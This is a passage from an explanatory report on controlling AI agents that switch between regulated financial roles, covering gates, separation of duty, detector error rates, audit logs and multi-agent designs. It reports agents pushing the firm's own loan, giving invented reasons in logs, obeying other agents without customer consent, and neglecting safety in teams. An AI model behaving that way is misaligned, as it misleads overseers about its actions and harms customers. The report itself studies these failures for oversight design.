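Creating a loan agreement is in *D′*, but an agent acting as adviser must pass the gate first. Selling the customer's fund without an instruction is outside *D′* in every role, so switching roles does not make it available.

The researchers, from Santander's AI Lab, also warn that a chain of actions can be unauthorised even when each agent has valid permissions. Suppose an adviser agent cannot submit loan applications but can send requests to a broker agent. If the broker agent treats such a request as the customer's own, it submits the application without the customer's consent. The software therefore has to trace each action back to whoever authorised it.

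### Running the example

The following pseudocode joins the parts. "Part" means a sentence or a tool call in the model's draft.

```
on each customer message:
    add to state.owed any duty the message triggers
    draft = model(message, state)

    for each part of draft:
        role = detect(part, message, state)
        decision = "release"

        if role is neither "information" nor state.active:
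            if gate(role, state) finds something missing:
                decision = "hold"
            else:
                finish or cancel state.open_work
                state.active = role

        if decision is "release" and part is a tool call
           and the tool is not allowed in state.active:
            decision = "block"

        log(part, role, decision, state, rule_version, evidence)
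        carry out decision
```

Here is the invented case, with the outside loan at 9.9% and the firm's own at 12.9%.

| Part of the agent's draft | Detected role | What the software does | Active role afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your cards cost you about £180 a month in interest." | Information | Releases it | None |
| "On your income, I'd sell £9,000 of your global share fund." | Adviser | Releases it once the customer knows what the service covers and the agent has the facts it needs | Adviser |
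| Tool call sending the customer's details to the outside lender | Broker | Holds it until the customer has seen the commission disclosure and agreed | Broker |
| "We can lend you £9,000 at 12.9%." | Lender | Cancels the outside application with the customer's agreement, then shows the reminder and the offer | Lender |
| "Pay half in August and we'll add the rest to the end." | Servicer | Releases it if the agent has enough information about the customer's situation | Servicer |
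| "Yes, I'd sell the rest of the fund." | Adviser | Holds it for a new suitability assessment | Servicer |

The case in the last row is the most delicate, because the firm would be advising a customer who owes it money. The software could let the agent finish the payment arrangement before offering a conversation with a human adviser. The duty of forbearance would stay in the record even while the adviser role was active.

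A customer may also ask something that involves two roles, such as "I'm going to miss a payment, so should I sell the fund?" The pseudocode handles this by checking each part of the draft separately. This works only if the detector can separate the parts, but a sentence such as "Selling the fund would let you keep up your payments" belongs to both roles.

### Dynamic separation of duty

Role-based access control, a model used in computer security, has formal rules for conflicting roles. An organisation assigns permissions to roles and roles to users, and each user can activate some of their roles in a session. Static separation of duty stops a user from holding conflicting roles, while dynamic separation of duty lets the user hold them but limits how many the user can activate at once.

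For example, a shop might authorise one employee as both cashier and supervisor. Supervisors approve corrections to a cashier's drawer, so the employee has to drop the cashier role and close the drawer before becoming supervisor.

The US standard for role-based access control expresses the dynamic rule with a set of conflicting roles *C* and a number *n*, which must be at least 2. If *A(s)* is the set of roles active in session *s*, then:

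*|A(s) ∩ C| < n*

No session may activate *n* or more roles from the conflicting set *C*. If *C* contains all four regulated roles and *n* is 2, the agent can have only one role at a time. Setting *n* to 3 would allow any two, including the troublesome pair of adviser and lender.

The firm can be more selective by writing several rules. It could set *n* to 2 for each of the pairs {adviser, lender}, {adviser, servicer} and {broker, lender}. The agent could then advise and compare loans at the same time, which customers may want, but it would have to drop the adviser and broker roles before offering the firm's loan.

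The rule only prevents an agent from having conflicting roles active at the same time within a session. An agent could recommend borrowing, drop the adviser role and offer the firm's loan a second later. The rule is still useful because switching roles creates a definite moment at which the gate can act. To restrict what an agent does based on its earlier roles, the firm needs a rule that takes history into account, such as the Brewer–Nash rules.

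### How often the detector would be wrong

Suppose a firm's agent has 1,000,000 conversations a year and 3% of them drift into advice. The detector flags 95% of the conversations that drift (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the rest (its specificity). These figures are invented to illustrate the scale of the problem.

| | Drifts into advice | Does not drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
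| Flagged | 28,500 | 19,400 | 47,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,500 | 950,600 | 952,100 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses 1,500 customers who receive advice without an adviser's protections, and it wrongly flags 19,400 conversations. About 59% of its flags are right. That share depends on how common drift is, as well as on the detector:

*share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × drift rate) ÷ [sensitivity × drift rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − drift rate)]*

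If better instructions cut the drift rate to 0.3%, the detector would miss 150 conversations, but only 12.5% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers who see seven false alarms for every real case may start dismissing every flag without checking it.

Missing a case and flagging one wrongly have very different consequences. At five minutes each, checking the 47,900 flags by hand would take about 4,000 hours. If the firm made the detector more cautious, raising sensitivity to 99% and lowering specificity to 95%, it would miss 300 conversations instead of 1,500, but reviewers would have 78,200 flags to check. That would add about 2,500 hours of work, or roughly two hours for each additional case found, which seems reasonable for advice about £12,000 of investments.

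These figures apply to whole conversations, but the detector in the pseudocode checks every turn. If the specificity were 98% for each turn and errors were independent, about 18% of ordinary ten-turn conversations, or some 177,000, would contain at least one false flag. A firm therefore can't interpret a supplier's accuracy figure without knowing whether it applies to a sentence, a turn or a conversation.

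Most flags don't need to reach a person. The software can prompt the model to rewrite the sentence as guidance, or start the adviser's process properly. A false flag then gives the customer a slightly duller answer. The firm would still need people to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, because it can't estimate from the flags alone how many cases were missed.

### What the log has to keep

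A useful log records the active role, the version of the rules that the gate applied, and the evidence behind each decision. For the sentence "On your income, I'd sell £9,000 of your global share fund", the evidence would include the income figure and its date, the list of debts, the fund data and the service explanation that the customer saw. The log should also keep drafts that the software held or blocked, because the conversation alone would not show a reviewer that the agent had, for example, tried to recommend the firm's loan nine times.

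Han gives the name "Verifiability Gap" to the shortfall between the evidence that an agent's authority calls for and the evidence a firm has kept. For one decision:

*gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)*

A firm can close the gap by keeping better records or by giving the agent less authority.

A recorded decision cannot always be reconstructed. Han trained two versions of a simple credit model, the second on more data, and compared them on 1,937 real applications. The versions were almost equally accurate overall but decided 23 applications differently. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the 0.55 threshold for refusal, so a refusal became a referral to a person. A lender that had kept only the second version could not reproduce the refusal, and any explanation from that version would be for the referral instead.

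Firms that rent a model have less control. Han put 32 constructed financial cases to four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The usual decision in each case stayed the same through the second release, but by the later releases it had changed in about three of the 32 cases, always towards more caution. Users of a later model could also no longer set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

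Han therefore recommends keeping the model itself where possible, along with its settings, the exact inputs and results of tool calls, the messages between agents and the thresholds in force. If the supplier won't allow this, the firm can run a model on its own computers or delegate less. Han also wants firms to reauthorise an agent whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. A new version of a role-tracking system's detector should trigger the same review.

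Consistency is a poor substitute for this evidence. In one test, a small model with randomness turned off gave the same answer every time for 32 real credit applications because it approved all of them, including 12 that an earlier credit model had refused. A role detector that labelled every sentence "information" would be just as consistent.

More records do not help if they contain invented reasons. If the agent writes "I switched to lender because the customer asked for our loan", the log has only the model's account of the switch. The gate's record of the conditions it checked is better evidence. *FCA AI strategy* treats explaining what happened, and in what order, as part of explaining a broking decision. Despite its title, it is documentation for a demonstration system called Lending Agent, which it describes as a research artefact, not a regulated service.

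The log will also contain job losses, debts and perhaps health details. The firm has to restrict who can read it, or the log could undo the separation between roles.

### One agent, several agents or a person

A role state can control one agent that changes role, or direct each request to a separate agent. It can also send the customer to a member of staff.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
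|---|---|---|
| One agent that switches | The customer has one continuous conversation, and the agent has all the facts | Text from the old role can influence the new one |
| A separate agent for each role | Each agent has its own instructions, tools and memory | Facts can disappear at handovers, and no agent may take responsibility for the whole result |
| Handover to a person | Human judgement in unclear or sensitive cases | Cost, delay and dependence on the reviewer's skill |

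Cummins and colleagues favour several agents because a single agent would check its own work. A firm could find it hard to show a supervisor that such a check was independent. Using separate agents also resembles the way financial institutions divide sales, risk and compliance among departments.

Experiments give reason for caution. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times.

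Teams generally gave more weight to cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't infer how a team will behave from the model's quality or from its results on a different task.

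Diffusion of responsibility was the main cause on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, to discover harm and to fix the harm they found. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The link was weaker on the news task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the team and to make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's work.

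This finding is a problem for role-limited tools, which deliberately keep each agent within its own task. If the servicing agent learns that the original advice was based on the wrong interest rate, it has no tool for reopening the advice, and its instructions are about payments. The firm should therefore give every role a tool for reporting suspected faults in another role's work, and put someone in charge of the customer's overall outcome, with power to stop any role. A written description of a good outcome across all four roles would be the equivalent of the safety document.

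The result also weakens the case for the Strathclyde framework's largely flat structure, in which each agent has its own function and none has overall authority. The comparison is imperfect because a Boundary Agent answers a narrow question about one draft, which may be easier than judging a whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models and did not test a regulated workflow.

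Changing only the number of agents can change the decisions. Han ran the same 32 cases through one agent and through a chain of ten, using the same small model with randomness turned off. Each arrangement gave a stable decision in every case, but the two agreed in only 16 cases. A firm that splits its agent into four should therefore test the new arrangement as it would a new lending policy.

Handover to a person suits cases where the firm's and the customer's interests diverge most, such as advice to someone in arrears. The person taking over needs the role state and the log, so that the customer does not have to explain the job loss again. That person also needs to stay competent, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years can't meaningfully review a credit agent. They recommend measuring reviewers' skill before automation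 begins, then giving reviewers regular practice on realistic cases.

For the invented example, the best starting point seems to be one agent with a role state, an independent detector, and a human adviser for the hardest turns. This design avoids most handovers between models and keeps the advice check separate from the agent that writes the advice. Separate agents make more sense where the firm needs to keep some information apart, such as advice notes from loan pricing.

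### When every part complies and the result does not

A workflow as a whole can treat a group unfairly even when every role in it passes its own checks. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues showed how this can happen in a simulation with 200 credit components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group had short credit histories ("thin files"), so the components' estimates for that group were less certain.

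Each component reduced its estimate according to that uncertainty:

*score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty*

Two applicants each have an estimate of 0.60, with caution set at 0.4 and the pass mark at 0.45. The applicant with uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.48 and passes, while a thin-file applicant with uncertainty of 0.65 scores 0.34 and fails. The local check tested only whether applicants with the same score got the same decision, and every component passed it every time.

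The components grew more cautious as they responded to a shared signal about losses, and the gap in approval rates between the groups rose from 5 to 41 percentage points without any local violations. When the researchers added a monitor for the overall gap, which reduced the authority of the worst components and corrected the rest, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The monitor had instant access to the true gap, which a real lender's monitor would not have. The simulation demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how often banks discriminate this way.

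In the four-role workflow, the equivalent check would follow customers from their first question to their last payment. An adviser agent might recommend borrowing slightly more often to one group, a broker agent might find that group fewer lenders, and a lender agent might charge it slightly more. The combined difference could exceed its limit even if each agent stayed within its own.

The researchers also tested an early warning that compares the current mix of decisions with the expected mix. In a second simulation, it triggered a median of 65 steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. They had designed the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first, which favoured the early warning. A firm could still apply the idea cheaply by tracking the share of conversations that the detector flags as advice. If that share jumped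 from 3% to 5% after a supplier's update, the firm should investigate before any customer complains.

### Signed mandates and agent protocols

The role state records what the firm's agent is doing. When a customer uses their own agent, the firm also needs to know what the customer has permitted. A signed mandate is one way to record that permission.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, uses mandates to record a customer's permission for purchases. In its original version, an intent mandate sets the limits for purchases an agent makes while the customer is absent, and a cart mandate records the customer's approval of specific items at a specific price. The customer's device signs the mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the text.

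In the earlier example, where loan payments were limited to £300 a month, a bank that checked a signed mandate could refuse the £3,000 payment before any money moved.

The same method could strengthen the gate. Before the broker sends an application, the customer could sign "Send my details to this lender for £9,000 over 36 months at no more than 9.9%." The signature would prove what they agreed to, but not that they understood it or that borrowing suited them. It also would not show which role the firm was in when it asked.

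Firms also have to recognise the agent itself. One shared method for doing so is Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, in which agents sign their requests so that a shop can verify them. For UK finance, the Mills Review makes enabling "the foundations for agentic finance" one of its seven priority recommendations to the FCA. According to the review, if such trust frameworks led enough people to delegate their finances to agents, money could move continuously as each agent looked for a better deal, which could change how firms price savings and insurance.

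### Which designs have evidence behind them

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Role state with all five parts | Proposed here by combining existing ideas; no published test |
| Tools limited by role | Tested in software experiments, but not across the four regulated roles |
| Approval tied to a version of the evidence | Kurz and colleagues tested it with simulated clients |
| Strathclyde's five agents | Proposed only |
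| A lead responsible for the whole team's result | Srinivasan and colleagues tested it on software and consulting tasks |
| Monitoring of combined outcomes | De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested it in simulation |
| Keeping the old model to reconstruct decisions | Han tested it on real credit applications, outside a live lender |
| Signed consent to a change of role | Proposed only |

Organisations have used dynamic separation of duty for decades to control human users, and its logic does not depend on experiments. But whether a detector can identify an agent's role accurately enough for the rule to work is still untested.

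### The FCA's good and poor practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026 and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice. They come from the FCA's supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. The examples help firms apply existing rules to AI and do not create separate AI rules.

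LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reported at the end of November that the FCA believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Role-limited tools and a gate are two ways to implement such limits in software.

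Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples, prepare evidence and repeat the exercise regularly. If an agent has several roles, the firm's list of AI uses should have an entry for each role and each switch between roles, because a single entry called "customer assistant" would not show when the firm's duties change.

Operational resilience matters to the design because the detector or the role state could fail while customers are still writing. The agent could then give only general information, with every regulated tool switched off. The software should send messages about missed payments straight to a person, since the firm's duty to those customers continues during an outage.
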